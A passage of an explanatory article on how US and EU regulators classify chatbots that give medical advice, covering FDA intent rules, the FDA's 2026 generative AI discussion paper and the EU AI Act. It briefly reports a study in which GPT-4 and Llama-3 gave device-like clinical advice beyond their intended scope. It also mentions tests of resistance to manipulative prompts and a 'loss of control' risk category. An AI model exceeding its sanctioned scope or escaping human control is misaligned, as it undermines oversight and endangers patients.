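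The FDA's method still works for the chatbot, but it saves the maker much less effort. It saves effort when most of a product's other functions don't affect the one under review, because the maker can set them aside after a short assessment. A chatbot has an open-ended number of other functions, and all of them use the weights that produce the diagnosis. The maker would have to retest diagnosis after every update to those weights, using patients who chat first or are frightened as well as tidy descriptions of symptoms.

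The maker could restore some separation by keeping a second copy of the weights for medical questions and leaving it unchanged while updating the other. Updates to how the model handles small talk would then not alter the diagnosis. The maker would also have to run two models and send each message to the right one. Patients would still mix small talk with symptoms, so the medical copy would need testing on both.

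### Is a language model like a phone?

The FDA doesn't regulate general-purpose computing platforms, such as the phone that runs the skin cancer app, although it may assess how they affect a device. A general-purpose model may seem to belong in the same category because it usually comes from a different company than the medical product, its developer may have no medical purpose in mind, and many products run on it.

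The FDA has accepted part of this comparison. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers, the agency wrote that such models generally aren't meant for a specific medical use, though a product built on one may be a device. It compared the models with off-the-shelf software. A device maker that uses such software gives up control over how it changes but remains responsible for the device's safety. The FDA took a similar position in an August 2026 discussion paper. Under that paper, the device maker must evaluate the finished device, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

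Comparing a language model to a phone works less well for explaining where a diagnosis comes from. A phone follows instructions that the app's maker wrote. If the patient moves the skin cancer app to another phone with an equally good camera, she should get the same result. If the chatbot's maker switches to another language model, the diagnosis may change, because the medical knowledge is in the model's weights.

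The maker can also specify what it needs from a phone, such as a minimum screen resolution. It's hard to do the same for a language model. FDA officials noted that a small change in the wording of a request can change the answer, that nobody can reasonably test every possible input, and that device makers may struggle to learn how a model was built or what data went into it.

Finally, an AI product can take on a medical function by accident, whereas a phone doesn't. The officials gave the example of a product that is meant to summarise a patient's conversation with a clinician but might invent a diagnosis that neither of them had raised. That diagnosis would fall under the FDA's review, even though the summarising function doesn't.

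How well the comparison holds depends on the design. In the diagnostic app, the language model's role is similar to the camera's in the skin cancer example. It turns the patient's account into data that another program analyses, and the maker can test whether the data are good enough. In the chatbot, the language model has the same role as the skin cancer detector, so its ability to hold casual conversation would be a poor reason to leave it out of the review.

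### Software modules in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) addresses the same problem in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025). The group consists of member state representatives and is chaired by a representative of the European Commission. Its guidance, like the FDA's, isn't binding.

The MDCG considers each module of a software product separately, where a module is a part that does a particular job. A hospital program might have one module for invoices, another for patients' medical histories and a third for planning radiotherapy doses. Only the dose planner has a medical purpose, so only it has to meet the medical device rules. Whether software is a medical device does not depend on the operating system or server it runs on, or on the risk of harm.

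The MDCG also says makers have to show that the whole combination is safe and that the other modules don't impair the medical one. In one example from the revised guidance, a medical extension works through the screen of a host program that isn't a medical device, and the extension's maker must include the host's interface in its usability and clinical evaluations. A company that added a symptom checker to someone else's chat window would be in much the same position.

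Each medical module gets its own risk class. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a decision based on wrong information could cause serious deterioration or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. On a plain reading, a program that checks for heart attacks would be in class III. When several rules apply to the same device, the strictest one applies.

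The EU therefore classifies separate modules by their own functions, but gives a single device the class of its highest-class function. Suppose a company sells a heart attack checker together with a posture analysis program that would probably be in class IIa by itself. Each can keep its own class if they are separate modules, but both would be in class III if they were one device. The company therefore has a reason to draw a clear boundary between them.

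The EU and US approaches differ most over that boundary. The FDA counts purposes and then looks at how well the maker has separated them. The MDCG expects the maker to mark out the modules, document how they connect and tell users which ones are certified as medical devices. The diagnostic app could meet this requirement because its language model and risk calculator are separate programs. The chatbot has no module for diagnosis. The MDCG also warns makers not to leave non-medical features out of the intended purpose when the medical software needs them to work, and the chatbot can't diagnose anything without the weights it uses for small talk. Its maker would probably have to have the whole chatbot assessed, in the class required for its most dangerous medical use.

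## When does a general chatbot's medical advice become a regulated function?

In the last comparison, the makers of the app and the chatbot both openly offered diagnosis, so each product had a device function to review. Most companies that sell general chatbots don't offer diagnosis, and they disclaim medical use in their terms. Whether such a chatbot's answer to the patient about her chest is a device function depends on the intent that US law attributes to the company.

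### How regulators establish intent

The FDA judges whether a chatbot's medical advice is a regulated function by the company's "objective intent". The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations covers spoken statements as well as labels and advertising, so an executive's claim on stage that a chatbot outperforms doctors might be evidence of that intent. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021) notes that the FDA added "design or composition" to the rule that year. It also lists internal company documents, directions to the sales force and a product's "well-known uses and abuses" as possible evidence.

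A company's knowledge of how people use its product can also be evidence of the use it intends. But if the FDA has already authorised a device, or exempted it from review, the agency won't conclude that the maker intends a new use solely because the maker knows that health professionals use it that way. Doctors can therefore use an approved device for an unapproved purpose without putting its maker in breach. This exception is little help to a chatbot company, because the FDA has never authorised the chatbot and the patient isn't a health professional. On a plain reading, the rule allows the FDA to treat the company's knowledge that millions of people ask about symptoms as evidence of intent, but doesn't require it to.

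A product's intended use can also change as it passes from one company to another. A distributor that intends a different use from the manufacturer's has to supply labelling for the new use. By the same logic, a clinic that puts a general model on its website as a symptom checker gives it a medical purpose that the model's developer may not have intended.

Once a function counts as a device, the maker's duties depend on whether it is in Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) or Class III (high risk). All makers must follow general controls, such as registering with the FDA, labelling the product properly and reporting injuries. Class II adds special controls written for a type of device, such as tanning lamps, which raise the risk of skin cancer and which the FDA moved from Class I to Class II in 2014. Most Class II makers also have to file a 510(k), a notice showing that the device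 is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If there's no such device, a maker with a low- or moderate-risk product can ask for a De Novo classification. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, for which the maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective.

### Advice that the FDA leaves alone

Two exclusions in the 21st Century Cures Act matter most for a chatbot, and the FDA revised its guidance on both in January 2026. One covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on January 6 and reissued on January 29, the agency explains four conditions that such software must meet to fall outside the definition of a device:

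1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't mainly rely on the software.

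The patient's chatbot fails the third condition because the patient isn't a health professional. The FDA says software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although it chooses not to enforce its rules on some low-risk products of this kind.

A doctor who typed the same symptoms into the same chatbot would be closer to the exclusion, but urgency might rule it out. The FDA doesn't intend to regulate a program that gives a doctor a patient's risk of future heart trouble based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It does intend to regulate the same program if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours, because a doctor in a hurry can't properly check the reasoning. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, complain that the FDA doesn't explain where the line falls between 24 hours and "future". They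 also point out that under the previous guidance, from 2022, software that gave a doctor a single recommendation was a device. The FDA still considers it one, but now says it won't enforce its rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For developers, this has the same effect as an exemption, but the agency can withdraw it.

The fourth condition is hard for any language model to meet. The FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. A chatbot can cite a guideline for the doctor to read, but the citation doesn't show that the model used the guideline to reach its answer.

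The other exclusion covers general wellness. Under *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA leaves a low-risk product alone if its only purpose is general wellness. A program may track sleep, help someone manage stress or encourage exercise that "may help living well with" type 2 diabetes, but its maker may not claim that it treats an anxiety disorder or diagnoses obesity. The FDA also looks at what the product does, so one that names specific diseases or prompts the user to take medical action isn't a wellness product, however it is advertised.

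As a wellness product, a chatbot can coach a patient on sleep and diet, but it can't tell her that she may be having a heart attack and should go to hospital. A wellness watch that picks up an odd reading may only suggest that seeing a professional could help, without calling the reading abnormal or naming a condition. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this restriction to confuse people.

So neither exclusion covers the answer the patient is likely to want. The FDA still doesn't review the chatbot, because its maker disclaims any medical purpose and the agency hasn't treated it as having one.

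### When a chatbot behaves like a device

In *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output*, published in npj Digital Medicine in March 2025, Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter tested how far a model's behaviour can depart from its declared purpose. They wrote cases in which a clinician enters information about a patient, asks for advice, and then asks for more as the patient's condition changes. They gave the cases to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3.

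They took their criteria from the FDA's guidance on decision support and showed the models one or several examples of answers that would keep software outside the definition of a device. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, they ran every combination of inputs five times and calculated the share of answers that met each criterion.

Both models gave device-like advice across a broad range of clinical settings, especially in emergencies, even after being shown examples of acceptable answers. For a probable cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. But both also recommended supplemental oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested placing an intravenous catheter, which are tasks for trained staff. A company couldn't have kept its model unregulated by showing it examples of acceptable answers.

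The study is good evidence about two models that developers have since replaced, but it can't show how often newer models, which follow instructions better, would cross the same line. It measured what kind of advice the models gave, so a device-like answer could be right or wrong. The result also doesn't make either model a device in law, because the study classified outputs and the statute depends on the maker's intent.

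Medical disclaimers, the most visible sign of that intent, have been disappearing from chatbots' answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) screened models' responses to 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images for disclaimer phrases. The share of outputs with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 among language models, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 among models that interpret images. A company's terms of service may still exclude medical use, but patients are much more likely to read the answer than the terms.

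Critics argue that the FDA already has enough evidence of intent for some products. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, a publication of Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's dedicated health feature, includes diagnosing from symptoms and referring people for care. They call it an unregulated medical device and want the FDA to intervene. Their argument is stronger for ChatGPT Health than for the general chat window because OpenAI named and built the feature for health questions. ECRI, a patient safety non-profit, ranked misuse of chatbots in healthcare first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*.

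### A language model that the FDA has cleared

The FDA has cleared at least one device that uses a language model, UpDoc, which received its clearance on December 23, 2025 through a 510(k) and so didn't need a new category or law. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as a narrow function that works under a clinician's supervision. The language model conducts the conversation, while a fixed set of rules, which always gives the same result for the same inputs, governs the medical decisions. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for AI companies, stresses that the FDA did not clear "an autonomous LLM physician".

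UpDoc's design resembles the diagnostic app from the last section, where a language model collected the symptoms and a conventional program calculated the risk. That separation gave the FDA a limited function to review. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, according to MedTech Dive, but most don't use generative AI. Authorising a chatbot that answers any medical question from its own weights would be a much larger step.

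### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper that asks the public 26 questions. The agency accepted comments until October 19 under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA states that the paper changes no policy, sets no expectations for future applications and doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

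RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices* (2026) reports that the FDA usually evaluates software by testing a representative sample of its inputs and outputs, but doubts this is practical for generative AI. The paper's alternative first rates each function's risk on two axes.

One axis measures how independently the function acts. The lowest level is non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease. The next level is action-directing information, such as telling someone to go to an emergency department. Above that, the software acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts entirely by itself. The other axis measures the consequences of relying on a wrong answer, from limited to severe.

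A function can rank high on one axis without ranking high on the other. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low on severity. Advice about whether chest pain needs emergency care, or how to adjust a daily insulin dose, ranks high, although the software still only provides information. Among functions that act alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the standard method for assessing medical device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Lenz treats the activity axis as a stand-in for probability, because people catch fewer mistakes as software becomes more independent.

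The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree and judges it by substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it less directive. The agency is considering whether functions for patients are riskier than functions for professionals, since patients are less able to spot a bad answer. It would also judge a conversation by its likely course. A patient might ask what causes a tight chest and get a list of ten possibilities, which is non-directive. Five messages later, after she has mentioned moving furniture, the chatbot might tell her that she has strained a muscle and can wait until Monday, which falls in one of the more dangerous parts of the grid. A chatbot couldn't avoid this problem by sending everyone to hospital, because the FDA also counts needless escalation as a harm.

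### Ten benchmark elements

The FDA modelled its proposed evaluation of devices on the training of doctors. Examiners test a medical student's knowledge and judgement without covering every patient she might meet, supervisors watch her work, and further checks follow during her career. Device evaluation would begin with benchmarking, which means large-scale testing away from patients. According to Innolitics, the FDA lists ten elements, and a maker would use those that fit the device's purpose and risk.

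| Area | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Prompt escalation as a case develops, without too much reassurance or needless alarm |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to trick prompts, emotional manipulation and gradual drift, without refusing too much |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | No false confidence about disputed or outdated information |
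| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
| Clinical skill | Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions and no premature diagnosis |
| Clinical skill | Calculation | Correct doses and unit conversions, and attention to implausible values |
| Clinical skill | Communication | Clear, empathetic language that doesn't coerce or encourage blind trust |
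| Generalisability | Consistency | Stable answers when testers repeat or reword a question or extend the conversation |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Similar quality across demographics, dialects, accents and literacy levels |
| Agents | Multi-step action | Safe plans, recognition of tool errors and a human check before anything irreversible |

The scope element is the closest the FDA comes to testing separability, because it checks whether a device authorised for one function keeps to that function when users push it elsewhere. Weissman considers this hard, and told Penn LDI that language models will answer many questions they aren't supposed to. The list also puts empathy and emergency recognition in the same examination. If training a model to be warmer can make it less reliable, as Ibrahim and colleagues found, testing both together would show how a maker's attempt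 to improve one score affected the other.

The maker would run these tests on the finished device, not on the general-purpose model inside it, so two products built on the same model could get different results.

Device makers would set their passing scores in advance, and the people judging the answers would have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. The FDA is open to using another language model as a judge on the same terms. It is also wary of public benchmarks, because a model may have seen the questions during training, every good model may already score near the maximum, or the questions may not represent real patients.

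### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

A device that passes the benchmarks might still fail with real patients, so the FDA adds a second stage. It describes five approaches, which become more rigorous and expose patients to more risk as they go on. For a chatbot that advises people with chest pain, they might work like this:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The maker runs the chatbot on messages from past patients and compares its advice with what turned out to be wrong with them.
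2. **Shadow deployment.** The chatbot answers live messages, but nobody treating the patients sees its answers.
3. **Standardised patients.** Trained actors describe chest pain to the chatbot.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Doctors judge the chatbot's handling of real cases, perhaps without knowing which advice came from it.
5. **Prospective study.** Real patients use the chatbot and researchers follow what happens to them, in some cases with a randomised trial.

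The FDA says that a maker might not need a prospective study in every case. Where there is no single right answer, it suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or a median clinician in practice.

The agency asks how large these studies should be, which is a difficult question because showing a low miss rate takes many patients. Suppose the maker wants to show with 95% confidence that the chatbot misses fewer than one heart attack in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of no misses in *n* heart attacks would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches 2,995. The maker would need almost 3,000 patients with confirmed heart attacks and no misses, and an update to the model could put the result in doubt.

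### Monitoring after release

Partly for this reason, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A maker might rerun the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch for drift, a gradual decline in performance as patients or components change. The FDA also asks whether AI agents could do some of the supervising.

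Innolitics strongly supports trading study before release for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also says that studies before release can bankrupt companies. Its clients would benefit from a lighter burden. Patients would bear more of the risk, because some failures that a trial might have found would first appear in ordinary use. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

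Updates by the model's developer are a particular problem because the device maker doesn't control them. The FDA asks how a device maker should detect them and which ones should need the agency's permission. Under an existing tool, the predetermined change control plan, a maker describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA approves the plan in advance. This suits changes the maker controls or can foresee.

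### A confidential file on the model

A device maker may know little about the model inside its product. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File, in which the model's developer would give the FDA confidential information. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their own applications without seeing its contents. Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) compares this to drug manufacturing, where the maker of a gel capsule may not want to share its recipe with the companies that fill the capsules, but the FDA needs to know what the capsules are made of.

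The file might cover the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different patient groups, its safeguards and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use.

This is a modest version of the base layer that supporters of function classes suggest, but the file places no duty on the developer. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A company that sells a general model to millions of businesses may see little reason to open its records for the few that make medical devices, unless those customers insist.

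### What the FDA left open

The discussion paper is about devices, so it doesn't help determine whether the patient's chatbot is one, which Covington identifies as the threshold issue for many developers. The FDA acknowledges that companies are using generative AI for many purposes in healthcare and that some or all of these may fall outside its focus, but it doesn't specify which. Several of the paper's ideas about risk would be just as useful for judging intent. If a disclaimer doesn't make an instruction less directive, it is hard to see why it should count for much when the FDA decides what a company intends. The agency hasn't applied these ideas to intent, and a general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose would face none of the ten elements.

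Covington also points out that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III. The corners look simple to map, since an autonomous stroke treatment would presumably be in Class III, but the middle is much harder. A device normally has one class, which the FDA settles before sale, while a conversation can cross the grid in a few minutes. The agency could classify the device by the riskiest point a conversation is likely to reach, but then almost any chatbot that discusses symptoms would end up near the top. It could instead require the maker to stop the conversation from getting that far, but that depends on the scope controls that Weissman's study found unreliable.

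Lenz's more basic objection is that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write design requirements for a product whose answers vary and whose users can ask anything. Engineers derive a device's pass marks from those requirements, so she thinks this question should have come before risk and testing. She also doubts that the new terms "benchmarking" and "clinical confirmation" will help, because they mean roughly what device engineers already call verification and validation. Makers of products with several functions already have to work out how the other functions affect the one under review, and she is unsure whether the new terms will make this clearer or more confusing.

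A formal policy could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued the main guidance years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy case by case, accepting its first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them. UpDoc's clearance may become a similar precedent.

### Licensing AI like a doctor

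Some doctors and scholars would take the comparison with medical training further. The FDA cites a framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, published in JAMA in 2026, for licensing clinical AI the way authorities license clinicians. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI* describes a proposal for certification by either the FDA or a national public-private review board, which could also withdraw certification.

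Licensing is attractive because it suits something with a wide range of abilities. The FDA authorises a device for stated uses, whereas a doctor's licence lets her treat problems her exams never covered. Weissman has suggested a similar pathway for "generalized" decision support, which he thinks would probably be easier than confining a language model to a single use. He adds that nobody yet knows how to ensure that a product with such a broad scope is safe, effective and fair.

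The first legal doubt is that US device law depends on a device's intended use, and a general licence to practise medicine is hard to express as an intended use. Congress would presumably have to pass a law to create a review board that could withdraw certificates. US states license doctors, so a national licence for AI would also interfere with their role. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA uses the clinical model only as inspiration and would adapt it to device law. Lenz thinks that the proposed testing before sale fits within the FDA's existing processes but that the monitoring afterwards may need new powers.

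Comparing chatbots with doctors also raises practical doubts. A supplier can change what a chatbot knows overnight, unlike what a doctor knows, and a fault in a chatbot can reach everyone who asks a similar question, while a doctor makes a mistake with one patient at a time. Standards for people are also loose. Digital Health Insights notes that clinicians don't face a strict "three strikes" rule, which leaves the FDA without an existing limit on errors to apply to devices.

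A true licence would also change what the law classifies. The FDA's version still begins with a stated medical purpose, so it still classifies by function, though the functions are broader than before. A true licence would attach to the AI system itself and cover every medical question anyone asked it. That is closer to giving the whole product one class, at least within medicine. The licence would cover the patient's general chatbot only if the law required the company to seek one.

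## How does the EU AI Act separate models from their uses?

The EU AI Act classifies AI products separately from the models inside them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a staff research note last updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A company that trains a model and also sells a chatbot that runs on it, as OpenAI does, has duties for both.

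Few other places regulate models separately from their uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU. None of the others has a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models. Their prohibitions concern what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what AI can do.

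### Systems and their purposes

Under *Article 6* of the Act, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside body's assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as the medical device rules. Or its intended purpose may appear in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and democracy. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives scoring exams, sorting CVs and rating people's credit as examples. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy.

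If the patient, the programmer and the campaigner each used a separate product, those products would probably be classified differently. Under the EU's medical software guidance, diagnostic software nearly always needs an outside assessment, so it would be high-risk through Annex I. Annex III covers systems intended to influence how people vote, but not campaign-organising tools whose output voters never see. Neither annex lists code repair.

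Article 6 also exempts a system in one of the eight areas from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or prepares material for a human assessment. Software that puts CVs into a standard format might be exempt, but software that ranks the applicants wouldn't be, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that relies on an exemption has to document its reasoning and register the system.

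This resembles classification by function, except that each system gets only one class, even if it has several purposes. If a company offers its chatbot for ranking job applicants as well as for writing birthday poems, the whole chatbot is high-risk. This is the highest-class rule from the worked example, and it gives the company the same reason to drop the listed use or sell it as a separate product.

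### The Council's 2022 proposal

The Commission's original proposal, from 2021, classified systems only by intended purpose, which left a gap for products that had no particular purpose. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, tried to close this gap in the version it adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under the Council's text, a general-purpose system that might be put to a high-risk use would have had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, once the Commission had adapted them. A provider could avoid this by explicitly excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith and didn't count if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse.

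This test was too broad to distinguish between general-purpose systems, since people might use any capable chatbot to mark exams or sort CVs. Providers would either all have had to meet the full requirements or all have excluded those uses. The requirements also assume a known purpose. A company can't check that its data represent the people a system will judge if it doesn't know who they are. Annex III has no entry for helping someone build a weapon, which became one of the main worries about large models during 2023.

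In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for developers of what it called foundation models. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on models. In December the negotiators settled on a separate chapter, with fairly light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable.

### Models and their capabilities

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build systems on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training material. A provider that releases its weights under a free and open licence can skip the documentation, unless the model carries systemic risk.

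Systemic risk means, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the abilities of the most capable models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), a tenth of the figure in California's vetoed SB 1047. The provider must notify the Commission but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its size, training data, input and output types, and number of users. This power partly answers the objection that compute is a poor guide to ability.

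The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists model evaluations, incident reporting and adequate cybersecurity among the extra duties for models with systemic risk. None of these duties depends on what customers do with the model. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

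The model tier isn't one undivided class, however. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, which independent experts had drafted to help providers comply. Signing it is voluntary. Its chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that a signatory always has to assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks**, where a model makes an attack or accident easier or more damaging.
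- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence**, where a model helps with large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- **Harmful manipulation**, where a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people making high-stakes decisions.

A model enters the systemic-risk class because of the compute used to train it, but signatories then assess each type of risk separately. For each risk, the signatory defines its own tiers based on what a model can do and decides in advance which tiers it would accept. A model might be in a high tier for cyber offence and a low one for biology.

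The list therefore covers two of the three users' activities, but as dangerous abilities of the model rather than as purposes. A provider that sells its model only for fixing login pages still has to test whether the model could help an intruder, and a provider that never mentions politics still has to consider mass manipulation. The list has no counterpart to medical diagnosis, and loss of control isn't tied to any function.

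The Code has limited legal weight. Only companies that follow harmonised standards, the technical standards that EU bodies write to support a law, are legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament, the Commission presents the Code as a comparable compliance tool. By October 2026, the Commission hadn't yet requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

### Who takes over when the purpose changes

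The Act's rules for models and for uses both matter when a company adapts a general-purpose model for a particular purpose. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners (who train an existing model further), integrators (who build it into products) and deployers. The provider of a system and the provider of its model can be different companies, each with its own duties, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS. A fine-tuner becomes the provider of the altered model only if the change is large. The Commission's yardstick is whether the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵, and very few fine-tuners use nearly that much.

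A company that builds its own hiring tool on somebody else's model is the provider of that tool. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's updated text, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk also takes on the provider's duties. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system. A company also takes on these duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or, unless a contract allocates them otherwise, if it puts its own name on one.

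If a recruitment agency subscribes to a general chatbot and sets it up to rank applicants, the agency has to manage the risks and document the workings of a product whose weights it has never seen. The chatbot's maker must therefore give the agency enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing. Lawmakers spelled out these items in 2026 and added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for providers that don't comply.

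The maker can avoid having to give the agency documents and access by clearly specifying that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. An agency that does so anyway still becomes the provider, but without a right to that help it would struggle to meet its duties lawfully. The clause therefore works almost like a private ban on high-risk use. A maker that doesn't want high-risk customers loses little by adding it, but applicants are worse off if an agency ignores it.

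The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (published 19 May 2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude those uses. The whole system would then be high-risk, particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples, advertising or positioning promote them. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

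Article 25 shifts responsibility from the maker to the agency only if the system wasn't already high-risk. Under the draft, then, responsibility for the agency's ranking of applicants depends largely on how the maker presents its chatbot.

| How the maker presents the chatbot | Who has the provider's duties | What the maker owes the agency under the handover rule |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for any task, with no limits | The maker, because the chatbot is already high-risk | No handover takes place |
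| High-risk uses excluded in the terms, but an advert shows it ranking applicants | The maker, for the same reason | No handover takes place |
| Consistently limited to other uses, without forbidding conversion to a high-risk one | The agency | Documentation, known failure modes and access for testing |
| Conversion to a high-risk use clearly forbidden in all materials | The agency | Nothing |

The draft interprets the Act in a way that comes close to reviving the Council's 2022 proposal. Both treat a general product as high-risk by default and exempt the provider if it excludes high-risk uses in good faith. The draft's test is better because it depends on how a provider presents its product, which the provider controls, rather than on everything people might do with it. It could still cover a great many chatbots, since companies tend to sell them as tools that people can ask anything.

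The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. In the meantime, providers classify their own systems under the supervision of national authorities.

The draft answers the question of how much a disclaimer counts when the rest of a company's conduct contradicts it, which the FDA has left open. It offers less protection to the patient with tightness in her chest. Her case involves no equivalent of the recruitment agency, and she is neither a provider nor a deployer. Unless the maker's own materials make the chatbot a medical product, nobody takes on high-risk duties for the answer she gets. The draft also distinguishes intended use from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a company that consistently offers only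 general information could probably keep its chatbot out of the high-risk class, even if it knew that many users asked about symptoms.

### The dates after the 2026 changes

Most of this isn't yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
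| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers gave the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Because of the delay, the rules for models apply well before the rules for uses. For now, a recruitment agency that ranks applicants with a chatbot has no high-risk duties under the Act, while the company that trained the model must already keep documentation on it.

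Systems already on sale when the high-risk rules take effect will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A chatbot that gets a new model every few months may not stay exempt for long.

The Omnibus also divided supervision partly by function. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, now alone supervises most AI systems whose maker also trained the underlying model. National authorities still supervise the exceptions, which include AI in Annex I products and critical infrastructure, and some systems in finance, policing and the courts. If OpenAI sold a diagnostic device in the EU, a national authority would supervise it, while the AI Office would supervise a general chatbot running on the same weights.

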